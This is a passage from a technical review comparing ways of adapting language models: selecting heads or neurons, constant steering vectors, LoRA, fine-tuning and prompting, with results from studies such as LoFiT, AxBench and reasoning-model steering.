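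However, those heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained. The circuits found in the arithmetic models had 175 heads, including most of the original 72, and the added heads had the same kinds of functions. In another test, the researchers ran the original model and a fine-tuned one on the same question, then copied the outputs of the fine-tuned model's answer-fetching heads into the original. This gave the original the full improvement, so it could use the better outputs even though it couldn't produce them on its own.

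Fine-tuning can also hide an ability. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count b's. In some cases, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could succeed by counting a's and adding one. After gentle fine-tuning on such strings, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original ability to count a's. The researchers call a small addition like this a "wrapper". Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data could change the underlying computation.

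They found something similar in models that write children's stories. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, one model put a twist in 12% of its stories. Thirty steps of retraining raised this to 56%. A model that had never seen twists also started at 12% but reached only 31%. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, but the training losses show the same pattern.

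If fine-tuning has suppressed an ability through a few neurons, removing those neurons can restore it with little compute. This is a good reason to choose parts, but it applies only to abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

### One vector per layer

The most direct evidence that pretrained models already have the abilities that fine-tuning brings out comes from a method that selects no components. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, studied LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction $\Delta W$ to add to it. For an input vector $z$ with average $\mu$, the correction's output splits into two parts:

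$$\Delta W z = \Delta W\mu + \Delta W(z-\mu)$$

One part of LoRA's effect is the same for every input, and the other depends on the input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the constant part alone kept 85% of LoRA's gain. The researchers then trained a "shift adapter", which adds one constant vector to the residual stream at each layer.

| Method | Average accuracy | Trained numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B |
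|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 0 |
| Shift adapter | 74.6 | 40,000 |
| LoRA | 74.5 | 9.2 million |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.8 | about 1.5 billion |

The shift is the same for every question, so the frozen model has to compute whatever makes the answers differ. But a trained vector can also store new information. The researchers invented a letter cipher and a word lookup table, which the models could not have learned in pretraining, and the shift adapter did as well as LoRA on both. They therefore suggest checking whether a gain extends to inputs outside the training data. If it does, the model probably had the ability already.

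These results support the premise behind choosing parts, but they make searching for those parts seem less necessary. Training a shift adapter requires labelled data and gradient descent, but it doesn't require knowing which heads or neurons perform the task.

### Steering a base model to reason

Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, are a harder test because their extra training improves mathematics scores so much. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to get the same improvement by steering the base models, which had not had that extra training.

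They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards it. During a test, both models predict the next token, and the system keeps that token if they agree. Otherwise, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add to the base model, which then picks the token. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

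| Base model | How the reasoning model learned | Base | Steered | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitating a stronger model | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Imitating a stronger model | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% |
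| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitating a stronger model | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for models trained by imitation. The 11% average seems to include a model trained both ways, and is about 8% without it. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while imitation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what imitation teaches.

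For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the system steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of these pairs, choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method, and random vectors made the base model worse, so the content of the vectors matters. But the 32-billion-parameter base model scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter one, probably because of something other than mathematical ability, perhaps the form of its answers. Steering may have partly fixed this problem.

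This is an impractical way to avoid training because the reasoning model has to run the whole time, and anyone who has that model could use it directly.

Other work gives mixed evidence on how much ability is already in the base model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained constant vectors by reinforcement learning and nearly matched full fine-tuning on mathematics in almost every case. Its working assumption is that such vectors only amplify what a model already has, but the cipher result of Gröger and colleagues casts doubt on this. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a direction already present in a base model's activations that made the reasoning model fine-tuned from it go back and reconsider its steps, but the direction had no such effect on the base model.

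### Does it matter which heads are chosen?

*Inference-Time Intervention* adds vectors to selected attention heads without gradient descent. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) also selects heads but trains the vectors. It first trains scaling factors for every head and selects the 3% of heads with the largest factors. It then discards the factors and trains a constant vector to add to each selected head's output.

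The table gives the average accuracy of three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on three tasks: common misconceptions, family relationships, and questions based on an invented fact. Each task had 134 to 326 training examples.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 38.5 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 47.6 |
| Trained vectors, random heads | 69.4 |
| Trained vectors, heads chosen by Inference-Time Intervention | 71.9 |
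| Trained vectors, heads chosen by LoFiT | 73.4 |

Training the vectors accounted for most of the improvement. Training them on randomly chosen heads gave about 31 of the 35 points gained, and choosing the heads well added the other four. Using heads selected for another task lowered accuracy by up to ten points on misconceptions but made little difference on family relationships.

With 10% of the heads, LoFiT performed about as well as LoRA on these tasks, though slightly worse on commonsense and mathematics questions. It trained 12,000 to 20,000 numbers instead of several million. It also had fewer side effects in one test. After training on questions about misconceptions, Llama 2 7B averaged 60.5% on three other sets of questions with LoFiT, 58.8% with LoRA and 56.9% with Inference-Time Intervention, compared with about 60% before training.

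### Steering against a plain prompt

Prompting needs no search or training, so it is the first method that choosing parts has to beat. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 500 concepts, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept's presence, relevance and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one made it zero.

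| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to internal vectors) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Direction from a sparse dictionary | 0.16 | 0.17 |

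Of the methods listed here, selecting a ready-made direction from a dictionary is the most similar to choosing among a model's parts, and it ranked last. Prompting was far ahead in the larger model but tied for first in the smaller one. AxBench measures how well a method can insert a topic, so it shows little about whether a method can improve a skill such as mathematics.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the test was unfair to dictionaries. They labelled directions using the tags on Stack Exchange posts and tuned each direction's strength separately. This brought dictionaries close to LoRA's score, though still below prompting. But their method keeps only the 50 best matches between directions and tags, so a particular concept may be missing. For most of the forums they used, the whole experiment could take up to a day on a server with H100 chips.

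They also point out that the comparison favours prompting because developers had already trained these models to follow instructions. This matters for judging what steering can do in principle, but less for choosing a method, since the developer has already done that training.

Steering can improve by imitating what prompts do. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector everywhere. They trained a small function to set the strength at each token:

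$$A' = A + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot A + b)\,z$$

$A$ is the original activation, $z$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. If $w \cdot A + b$ is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the method adds $2\alpha z$ at the first and nothing at the second. The method did better than earlier steering methods on three benchmarks, and compared well with prompting on AxBench and at giving the model a persona. However, it learns from answers the model wrote when prompted, so it needs a prompt that already works.

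### What choosing parts requires

Choosing parts requires access to the weights. People who use a model through a company's website can write prompts, and some companies offer fine-tuning, but users generally can't switch off attention heads.

Choosing parts usually requires labelled examples and a search, while a prompt may need only a sentence of instructions. LoFiT needs a few hundred examples, and one search for harmful heads took far more computation than a round of fine-tuning would.

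Choosing parts also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. If a company changed its refund policy last week, no selection of heads will contain the new policy, but a prompt can state it and fine-tuning can teach it. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) shows a milder form of this limit in image generators, even with trained vectors. These constant vectors reproduced the gains from reinforcement learning, but only 68% to 83% of the gain from teaching a model the faces of six fictional people. A LoRA of the same size, which can respond differently to different inputs, recovered more.

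Prompting has weakened the original motive for choosing parts. When researchers trained masks on BERT in 2020 and 2021, fine-tuning was the obvious alternative because BERT does not follow written instructions. An instruction-tuned model can start a new task as soon as someone describes it.

### Memory, speed and removal

Choosing parts could still be worthwhile for reasons other than accuracy. Unlike prompting, keeping only some of a model's experts can make it smaller, as it did for EMO and DeepSeek-R1. Choosing parts has less of an advantage for storing many adapted versions of one model. A shift adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B takes only about 80 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so storing a list of heads instead would save little space in practice.

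The evidence on speed comes mostly from small classifiers. Keeping only selected neurons made BERT-type models about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, though they also needed trained prompts. Long prompts slow a model down by giving it more input to process. Adding a 1,000-token instruction to a 100-token question makes the input eleven times as long, unless the software can reuse earlier processing of the instruction. Selecting parts avoids this extra processing. Constant vectors do too, and they don't require finding a subsystem.

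Identifying which weights matter for a task can also help a model keep old skills while it learns new ones. Panigrahi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on three tasks in turn, and accuracy on the first task fell from 88.0% to 67.5%. When they trained only a small set of weights for each task and kept the earlier sets fixed, accuracy on the first task was 86.5%. This method prevents most of the forgetting but still involves fine-tuning.

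Removing unwanted behaviour may be the best reason to choose parts. A prompt that forbids a behaviour leaves the underlying ability in the model, and the experiment on stories with twists shows that fine-tuning can leave it there too. GRAM's deletable modules come closer to removing the ability, but developers have to build them in during pretraining. In ordinary models, reversing selected heads only halved toxic responses, and backup components may preserve an ability. A stricter test would be to retrain the altered model and check whether it relearns the behaviour faster than a model that never had it, as Jain and colleagues did for fine-tuning.
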